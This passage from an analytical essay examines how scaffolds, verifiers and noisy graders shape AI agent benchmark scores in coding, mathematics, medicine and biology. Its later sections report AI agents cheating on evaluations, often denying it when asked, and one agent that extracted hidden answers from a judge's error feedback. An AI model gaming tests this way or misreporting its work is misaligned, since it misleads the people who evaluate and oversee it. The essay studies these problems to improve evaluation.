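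The same noise probably inflates the HealthBench gains in the table. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38. If a response deserves 0.30 and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.24, it will pass 37% of the time, and at least one of three equally good responses will pass 75% of the time. The real inflation is smaller because the judge's errors tend to cluster on the same questions. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out over many submissions, which is true of an average but not of the best of several scores.

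Independent restarts show a similar split between benchmarks with and without tools. Ten short runs outscored one long run with the same total budget by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 6 on Terminal-Bench and 3 on each of the other two. A task counted as solved if any of the runs solved it. An agent with tools can find and correct its mistakes within one long run, so it has less need to start again. The newest models gained least from restarts, and three of them did worse with restarts on FrontierMath.

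With so few benchmarks, none of these patterns is strong evidence. Even if tools made no difference, the three benchmarks with tools would have the three largest gains one time in ten by chance. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each task is worth about 8 points. HealthBench differs from Terminal-Bench in its tools, length, answer format and grader, and also in how easy the work is to check.

### Splitting the work among several agents

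The gain may depend on whether a task can be divided into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organizing several agents, on six benchmarks and with up to nine models. Every design had the same tools and total computation. Because the single agent already had tools, the results concern only the gain from adding more agents.

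On Finance Agent, a set of tasks for a junior financial analyst, the average score rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a coordinator and helpers. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft, the average fell from 56.8% with one agent to 17.0% with several agents that didn't communicate. The study is known for these relative changes of +80.8% and −70.0%.

Judging from the records of the runs, this seems to be because some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. An analyst's question about a merger can be split into regulatory filings, news and effects on operations, with a separate agent looking into each. Crafting a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. A team of agents divided this into needless jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its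 budget on messages.

If verifiability predicted the gain, the ranking would be reversed. In PlanCraft, the game responds immediately to every move, while in Finance Agent, the agent gets no feedback on whether a financial analysis is right. But the study varied how the agents were organized and left their access to checks unchanged, so it doesn't directly contradict the thesis. It does show that a scaffold can add a great deal without a check. On Finance Agent, even agents that worked separately, with a program joining their findings together, beat the single agent by 57% in relative terms, so most of the gain didn't depend on cross-checking.

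Decomposability also has a weakness as a predictor. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score meant to measure how much each step depends on earlier ones. Finance Agent scored 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, so the score couldn't have predicted that one would gain and the other lose. The researchers explained the difference by reading the runs afterwards, which has the same problem as calling a task verifiable because a scaffold helped with it.

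### Room for improvement

A simpler possibility is that scaffolds help where the baseline is low. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified fits this estimate, because a single agent scored 52.2% and all four multi-agent designs lowered that score, by 2 to 15% in relative terms. Terminal-Bench fits less well. A single agent scored only 34.4%, but the best design raised that by 1.7% and the worst lowered it by 19.2%. Both benchmarks had only 20 tasks in this study, so small differences are weak evidence.

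HealthBench is a clearer exception, and it shows that a low baseline isn't enough to produce a gain. The median score was only 0.38, even counting just the best submission from each run. That left plenty of room for improvement, but a much larger budget added nothing.

### Information, planning and the choice of model

Starace's GAIA experiment is a difficult case for the thesis, because the gap between scaffolds reached 28 points even though the agent couldn't consult the grader. One of the three scaffolds has a reviewer that checks the work as it proceeds, and another writes a plan and carries it out without a reviewer. With Opus, the two did about equally well, raising the log-odds of success over the ReAct loop by 1.20 with the reviewer and 1.29 without. If checking were the main cause of the gain, the scaffold with the reviewer should have done better.

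Planning could be the cause, but so could access to information. The two better scaffolds had a web search tool, while the ReAct loop had a web browser that the agent had to operate step by step. On the harder questions, the ReAct loop averaged 22 tool calls, compared with 9 for the scaffold with the reviewer and 6 for the one without. Agents in the ReAct loop were also less likely to reach the right answer after a tool failed.

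The gap also depended heavily on the model. On the same harder questions, it was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the Claude models, once runs affected by the software defect were excluded, the most capable one had the largest gap, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. A comparison of fields that used only one model could therefore give a misleading ranking.

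On a benchmark of website tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of dependence. Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. The project covers nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but most had only one scaffold, which limits comparisons between fields. The researchers could compare a specialized scaffold with a general one on just two benchmarks. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research and 11 of 12 on software issues. Both kinds of task let the agent run code, so the results don't show how much a scaffold adds when the agent can't check its work. The researchers dropped a third comparison, on customer service, because the specialized scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.

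Their records of individual runs are more informative. On three benchmarks, agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13 to 87% more likely to succeed. One was AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks where verifying can mean comparing several search results. Agents can evidently do some useful checking without a test suite, although those already doing well may simply have had more opportunity to check. The records also show that in about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so a scaffold that crashes less often will score higher in any field.

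### Feedback in every field

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, covers a wider range of work. Its 134 tasks fall into six families, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. They can run their own checks at any time and can also submit work to a separate judge, which returns a score, a verdict or a critique. After 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 67.4 out of 100 on software, 55.0 on formal mathematics, 48.5 on science and machine learning, 47.0 on professional work, 39.3 on games and 36.5 on optimization.

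The numbers are final scores, not gains, and the scoring differs from task to task, so the order of the fields doesn't show whether verifiability predicts the gain. Software and formal mathematics come first, as they would in a ranking by verifiability. But optimization comes last even though a program can score every solution, probably because its problems are open-ended and a perfect score may be out of reach.

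The benchmark is more useful as an example of what happens when every field has feedback. On professional tasks, agents receive several rounds of criticism based on a rubric, much as a client might respond to drafts. The average score in all six families followed the same kind of curve over time:

S(*t*) = S_max / (1 + (*t*_mid/*t*)^*β*).

S_max is the level the curve approaches, *t*_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and *β* determines how steeply the curve rises. Each family has its own values for all three, so families that share this type of curve can still gain different amounts. The shared curve does suggest that agents can improve at professional work, as in the other families, once someone tells them what is wrong.

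On 17 tasks, the team also compared one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is how much building on earlier work and feedback adds beyond choosing the best of several attempts.

### Training and verifiability

Prior training may be the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If Wei's verifier's law is right, developers can train models most effectively in the fields with the best checks, so models will also be best trained to use tools and feedback there. Larger scaffold gains in software could then be due to that training, the checks, or both.

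AISI's results show that models differ in how well they use a larger token budget. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity task it could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about four hours of human work. Older models gained less from the same increase. The tasks were checked the same way for every model, so the difference must come from the models. Scaffold gains that are small in a field today might therefore grow with more training, even if the field's work becomes no easier to check.

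### Points, log-odds and training compute

Rankings of fields also depend on whether changes are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. In Kim and colleagues' results, the 80.8% relative gain on Finance Agent is larger than the 70.0% relative loss on PlanCraft, but in percentage points the loss is larger, at 39.8 points against 28.2.

Percentage points are also an imperfect measure, because they don't show what share of the failures was removed. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the failures, while going from 90% to 96% removes more than half. In log-odds, which account for this, the first rise is 0.41 and the second is 0.98. On the same scale, Finance Agent's gain is 1.16 and PlanCraft's loss is 1.86.

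However, the log-odds of a benchmark's average score can still mislead, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a scaffold raises the log-odds of success by 1 on every task. If the model has a 50% chance on each task, the average rises from 50% to 73%. If it has a 2% chance on half of the tasks and a 98% chance on the other half, the average rises only from 50% to 52%, even though the scaffold helps equally in both cases. Estimating the effect within each task, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their regression, avoids this problem but requires several runs of every task under each condition.

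A different approach converts gains into training computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain as

CEG = *C*′ / *C*,

where *C* is the computation used to train the model and *C*′ is the computation that would have been needed to reach the improved score without the scaffold. If a scaffold helps a model match one trained with five times as much computation, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. The measure puts a coding benchmark and a medical one on the same scale, and it suits forecasting because it relates scaffolds to the main driver of progress in models.

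Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of more than 10 for an agent scaffold on short Python programs, more than 20 for tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and more than 26 for using a trained verifier to choose among 100 solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the estimates are lower bounds, so they don't show which technique helped most. The models are also long out of date, and the study had too little data to estimate the gain for two of its three kinds of scaffold.

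The compute-equivalent gain would also be biased in a test of verifiability. Suppose that ten times as much training raises scores by 20 points in programming and by 5 points in law, and that a scaffold adds 10 points in each. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then about 3 times in programming and 100 times in law. It looks more valuable in law only because training raises scores less there. If training is most effective in the fields with good checks, this measure will make scaffolds look worse in those fields. The measure is useful for deciding how to spend money, but log-odds within tasks are better for finding out what a check does.

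### An experiment that changes only the check

More comparisons of existing benchmarks won't show whether verifiability predicts the gain, because fields differ in too many other ways. An experiment could keep the tasks, tools and model the same and change only the check. McFadyen and colleagues have already run the simplest version, in which the check is either on or off. A fuller version would vary the check's accuracy, cost and delay separately.

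Researchers would need tasks from several fields, each with a reliable grader that the agent can't see. Programs, short-answer questions and analyses of simulated data, like those in GeneBench, would all work. The agent would have a command that sends its current answer to the grader and returns "pass" or "fail", and the researchers would degrade this command in controlled ways:

- **Accuracy:** the command passes a set share of wrong answers, such as 0, 5, 20 or 50%. The verdict on a given answer has to stay the same, or the agent could submit it repeatedly and average out the errors.
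- **Cost:** each use takes nothing, a little or a lot from the agent's budget.
- **Delay:** the verdict arrives immediately, after some further work, or after a great deal of further work.

Four levels of accuracy, three prices and three delays make 36 conditions. With 200 tasks and three runs of each, the experiment would take 21,600 runs per model. Kapoor and colleagues did almost exactly that many runs for about $40,000, though runs with budgets of tens of millions of tokens would cost far more.

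The score should depend on the answer the agent finally chooses, not on its best submission. Each field would also need a condition with no check and one in which the agent can't run code. Otherwise the new command would seem to add almost nothing in programming, where the agent already has good checks.

The command should also reveal only a pass or a fail. *EdgeBench* describes an agent that, during the benchmark's development, was supposed to predict the flow of a fluid around a cylinder. The judge returned the size of the error in each case, and the agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from those errors. It scored a perfect 1.000 with a table of answers, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165.

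The thesis predicts that the gain will shrink in every field as the check gets worse, and that gains will be much more similar across fields when the checks are equally good. If large differences remain, decomposability, information or training must explain them. The thesis is wrong if agents with no check gain nearly as much as agents with a perfect one.

The experiment could also show whether slow checks and inaccurate checks affect an agent's scores differently. The algebra of repeated sampling suggests that false accepts lower S_max, the highest level an agent can reach in the curve above. A delay should mainly increase *t*_mid, the time it takes to get halfway to that level. The two effects would look the same in a short experiment, so some runs would have to continue until scores level off. The difference matters for forecasts because a field with slow but accurate tests, such as drug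 development, could eventually get the full benefit of a scaffold, while a field with quick but unreliable judgments might never get it.

The experiment would have to exclude legal advice and similar work, because no grader can judge it reliably enough. Researchers could instead measure how often the available critics in those fields accept bad work, how much they cost and how long they take, then look up the gain in the experimental condition that matches most closely.

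## What scores with and without a scaffold can be trusted to show

Until someone runs such an experiment, anyone who forecasts AI progress or buys an AI system has to rely on existing benchmark scores. Scores with and without a scaffold can both be misleading, and whether they are too high or too low depends largely on which checks the agent had and which ones its users will have.

When answers can be checked well, a score without a scaffold can greatly understate what a model can do with one. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's unaided score on PutnamBench was a poor predictor of what a mathematician with Lean could get from the model. A weak scaffold also makes scores too low, but by less. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Its default graph now leaves out the older runs.

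A score with a scaffold can make an agent look more useful than it is if the agent had a check that users lack. The 56% that DeepSeek's model reached on SWE-bench Lite, for instance, depended on hidden tests, which a developer with a new bug doesn't have. The score can also be misleadingly high because a program can pass its tests without being good enough to use.

### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

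In August 2025, METR compared automatic and human scoring of the same work. It took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers 20 minutes to four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, worked on the issues in a ReAct loop. An attempt succeeded if it passed all the tests from the original developer's solution, which the agent never saw. By that standard, the agent succeeded 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

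METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches and concluded that none could go into the project without substantial further work. The table shows how often they found each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
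| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the core function, the passing patches had these problems about as often as the failing ones. The researchers estimated that a passing patch needed 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original developers took. If that rough estimate is right, the patches had some value even though none was ready to merge, and a fair score for their usefulness would fall between zero and 38%.

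The sample was also very small. Even if half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of four was. Both projects have higher standards for documentation and testing than many software projects need. METR also did little to tune its scaffold.

### What maintainers accept

In a larger study that METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, without being told who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. Scores were on average 24 points lower when success meant a maintainer's approval instead of passing the tests,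 or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

The adjustment matters because expert reviewers are noisy graders. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. It therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so that 34% became 50%. More generally, if a grader accepts good work with probability *t* and bad work with probability *f*, then

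measured score = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × true score.

METR's adjustment assumes that reviewers never approve bad patches (*f* = 0). If reviewers approve 34% of a batch, including 10% of its bad patches, the true share of good patches is 41%, rather than the 50% the adjustment gives. So the adjusted results may somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage in getting a single attempt, since human developers can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence of a widening gap. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference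 was 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

METR's February 2026 progress report says that recent models appear to speed up software developers, while early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. The size of the effect is uncertain because some developers declined to take part in the study or withheld some of their work from it.

A maintainer's approval can be wrong too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents had written for performance problems. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 adequately improved performance on the main workload, while nine made no significant difference or made it worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a fix also passed on the unfixed code. Speed is easy to measure, but only one in nine fixes included a test of it. A field can have a good check that people don't use, and its benchmark scores will then overstate the quality of the work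 that gets through.

### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Hidden tests can make a score too low as well as too high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests fail correct programs because they require details the task description never mentions, and others pass incomplete programs because they check too little. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, they blamed weak tests more often than any other flaw, compared with 4.1% in a parallel review that relied more on AI agents.

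The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark. Faulty tasks also make scaffold gains harder to measure. Some of the benefit that McFadyen and colleagues found from oracle feedback on this benchmark may have come from agents guessing at requirements missing from the task description, which would not help a user.

One response is to build the maintainers' standard into the grader. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a patch passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would treat as mandatory. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark of 150 tasks, graded with a combination of hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers. Cognition reports a false accept rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. It also reports 40 hours of effort per task, or 6,000 hours for the whole set, so building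 a better grader takes a lot of work even in software.

Research without a clear target is harder still to grade. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". That qualification is a good example for other evaluators because it tells readers which kind of task the evidence covers.

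### Passing by cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task by breaking its rules, so an evaluator who counts passes without checking for cheating will overstate what they can do. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Telling them not to cheat reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

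*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more. The models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, so AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two models with the same pass rate may therefore have solved very different numbers of tasks without cheating.

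How evaluators treat cheating can even determine the result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

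In its 2025 guidance, the US standards agency NIST urges evaluators to look for cheating in transcripts and share what they find. Transcripts matter even more in fields where finished work is hard to verify, because graders have little other evidence. AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous in such fields.

### Small gains where checks are poor

Suppose a scaffold raises the score on a benchmark of legal memos or laboratory plans by two points. Scaffolds may not help with that kind of work, but it may also be that nobody tried the right scaffold or that the grader is too noisy to show an improvement.

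An evaluator can easily miss a gain by choosing the wrong scaffold. For example, one who had tried only self-checking on VisualBench would have missed the gains from a separate critic. The choice of scaffold also matters where checks are excellent, as the gap between the two simple Lean loops showed.

Noise shrinks the measured gain. It follows from the equation for a noisy grader that

measured gain = (*t* − *f*) × true gain.

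Suppose reviewers accept 68% of good work, as METR's maintainers did, and 20% of bad work. A true gain of 10 points would then appear as 4.8 points, which is much harder to distinguish from chance. With scores near 50% and separate tasks for each condition, an evaluator needs about 390 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, and about 1,700 to detect a 4.8-point gain. Few benchmarks that rely on experts have close to that many. Running both conditions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but the measured gain would still be about 4.8 points.

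An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by giving the agent accurate feedback on some of the tasks. If the agent's work improves, the model had more ability than the original score reflected. If it doesn't improve, and the grader's errors are small, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or skill.

A low score without feedback is therefore weak evidence of low ability. Suppose a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do some laboratory task with the help of experimental results, and that an unable model always scores low. If an able model would still score low 80% of the time without those results, a low score only reduces the probability that the model is able from 50% to 44%. In software, where the agent can run its code during the test, an able model might score low only 10% of the time, so a low score would reduce the probability to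 9%.

Users may well have feedback that the agent lacked during the test. A company with its own laboratory and experts could give the agent experimental results, as Ginkgo did for GPT-5, and plans like those that seemed to help the drug-discovery agents. This matters most to evaluators who want to rule out an ability, because an agent's low score when working alone is not a reliable upper limit on what a well-equipped team could do with that agent.

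### Disclosing the scaffold

Readers can't judge these scores unless they know what the agent could do. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers on how fully they describe their methods. Of the eight that introduced agent benchmarks, seven described the scaffold in part and one not at all. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every result come with a "Harness Card". The card would describe the agent's tools and budget, how the scaffold manages the model's context, when it retries or stops, what it records, how it verifies work, and where a person must give approval. Evaluators could then run all models in one fixed scaffold, or run several models in several scaffolds and report the effects of both the model and the scaffold.

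The paper tried the second approach with three models and three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The models' order also reversed in six of nine comparisons. Dan and colleagues' larger comparison found almost the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' designs. The smaller study's three models were chosen because they had similar scores, and its weakest scaffold had no retries or verification. With two runs per task, the differences of 2.5 to 5 points between models and many of the reversals could also be due to chance.

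A disclosure should make clear which decisions the model makes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares scaffolds that carry out every critical step with ones that leave those steps to the model. The first kind produced the highest average scores and hid the differences between models. Its scores are useful to a buyer who will use the same scaffold, but they are a poor way to find out which model is more capable.

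*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes extending disclosure to changes that a scaffold makes during a run, and naming the scaffold in safety results. It cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which the tendency to attack systems outside a task's scope could be over 100 times lower in a production scaffold than in a research one. Cheating rates, like coding scores, therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

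### What to expect from each kind of check

The expected gains below are rough judgments based on the evidence in each field. They assume the agent can use the check, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Check | Expected scaffold gain | Likely error | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Large | Score without a scaffold is much too low; score with one is too high if formal statements are wrong | Both scores, attempts per problem, and an audit of the statements |
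| Tests the agent can run | Large for running code, usually small for a richer scaffold | Score without a scaffold is too low; score with one overstates usable work | Both scores, and the share of passing work that reviewers accept |
| Simulator or predictor | Moderate, and may shrink in a long search | Score is too high where the search exploits the predictor's mistakes | Number of candidates scored, and results from a laboratory or an unused predictor |
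| Laboratory assay | Uncertain without results, possibly large with them | Score without results is too low for users who have a laboratory | Rounds, cost, assay error, and a comparison with feedback |
| Model critic with a rubric | A few points, sometimes more | Too high if the work suits the judge's tastes; too low if noise hides a gain | The judge's agreement with experts, and whether the critic and judge share a model |
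| Expert opinion | Largely unmeasured | Noise hides real gains, and experts' guidance could raise the score | Agreement between experts, and the smallest gain the test could detect |

An evaluator can produce this information in six steps:

1. State the baseline. This should be a single answer from the bare model where the task allows one, along with a minimal loop.
2. Disclose the scaffold, including any access to the grader's verdicts and any human help.
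3. Plot the score against the budget, so readers can see whether it was still rising at the limit.
4. Run the agent with and without the check, and keep its other tools the same. If the field has no affordable check, supply one for a random subset of tasks.
5. Measure the check's errors on good and bad work from the current model, since they vary between models.
6. Have experts review a sample of the results without knowing their origin, mixed with human work, and read the transcripts for cheating.

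### A coding test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how useful a model would be for fixing bugs, and tests it on 200 issues from private projects. All figures here are invented. The model solves 34% of the issues when it receives the relevant files and answers once. It solves 48% in a minimal loop that lets it read and edit code but not run it, 68% when it can also run code, and 71% in a richer scaffold.

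Running code therefore adds 20 points, and the richer scaffold adds 3, which could be due to chance. If the agent is also told whether its patches pass the hidden tests, it solves 79%. The evaluator should report that figure separately, because users won't have those tests. The evaluator should also compare the hidden tests with the projects' own tests. If 40% of the patches that fail the hidden tests pass the projects' own, the agent will often stop too early, and a larger retry budget will add little.

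The 71% corresponds to 142 patches. Transcripts show that the agent cheated on eight of them, which leaves 134, or 67%. Maintainers then review 60 of these, mixed with 30 good human patches and 30 patches with a fault that the tests miss. They accept 33 of the 60 (55%), 24 of the good patches (80%) and three of the faulty ones (10%). The equation for a noisy grader gives the share of the agent's passing patches that are really acceptable:

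(0.55 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 64%.

Multiplying that by 67% gives 43% of all issues. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, not counting the uncertainty about the reviewers. The evaluator can report that the model solves 34% of issues in one answer and 67% in the richer scaffold, and that maintainers would probably accept its work on 31 to 55%. A single score of 71% would not have shown how much the model depends on running code or how much work is left for the maintainers.

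### A biology test

Now suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the model can help make enzymes more resistant to heat. The figures are again invented. The test covers 60 enzymes. For each one, the agent submits one altered version, and a laboratory later tests whether it still works after heating. The bare model succeeds on five enzymes (8%). With a scaffold that includes a structure predictor, it succeeds on eight (13%).

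The gain is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 16, so the test can't distinguish a scaffold that does nothing from one that triples the success rate. The assay's errors add to the uncertainty. Suppose controls show that it passes 95% of working versions and 5% of those that don't work. Then about three of the bare model's five successes are probably false. The same equation corrects the scores to 4% and 9%. Repeating the measurement for every apparent success would improve the test with little extra work.

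Neither score shows what the model could do for a team with a laboratory. If the scaffold proposes 20 versions of each enzyme and submits one that passes the assay, the formula for repeated sampling predicts a success rate of 62% instead of 9%. The real rate would probably be lower, because when one design for a hard target fails, the others tend to fail too, as happened with Claude's protein binders.

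Measuring the real figure for all 60 enzymes would take 1,200 assays, but the evaluator could test 15 chosen at random with 300. A laboratory would improve anyone's guesses, so the test also needs a control in which a standard design method, without the model, gets the same number of assays. If the agent succeeds on nine enzymes and the standard method on eight, most of the agent's success is due to the laboratory. If the standard method succeeds on only two, the model probably adds a good deal, and its 9% was a poor guide to its ability.

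Giving the agent its 20 assays in two rounds of ten would show whether it learns from the results or only benefits from having more candidates. Enzyme specialists should also review some of the successful versions, because one that survives heating may still be useless if cells produce very little of it. The report would then list the agent's success rates with no laboratory results, with one round and with two, alongside the standard method's rate with the same number of assays.
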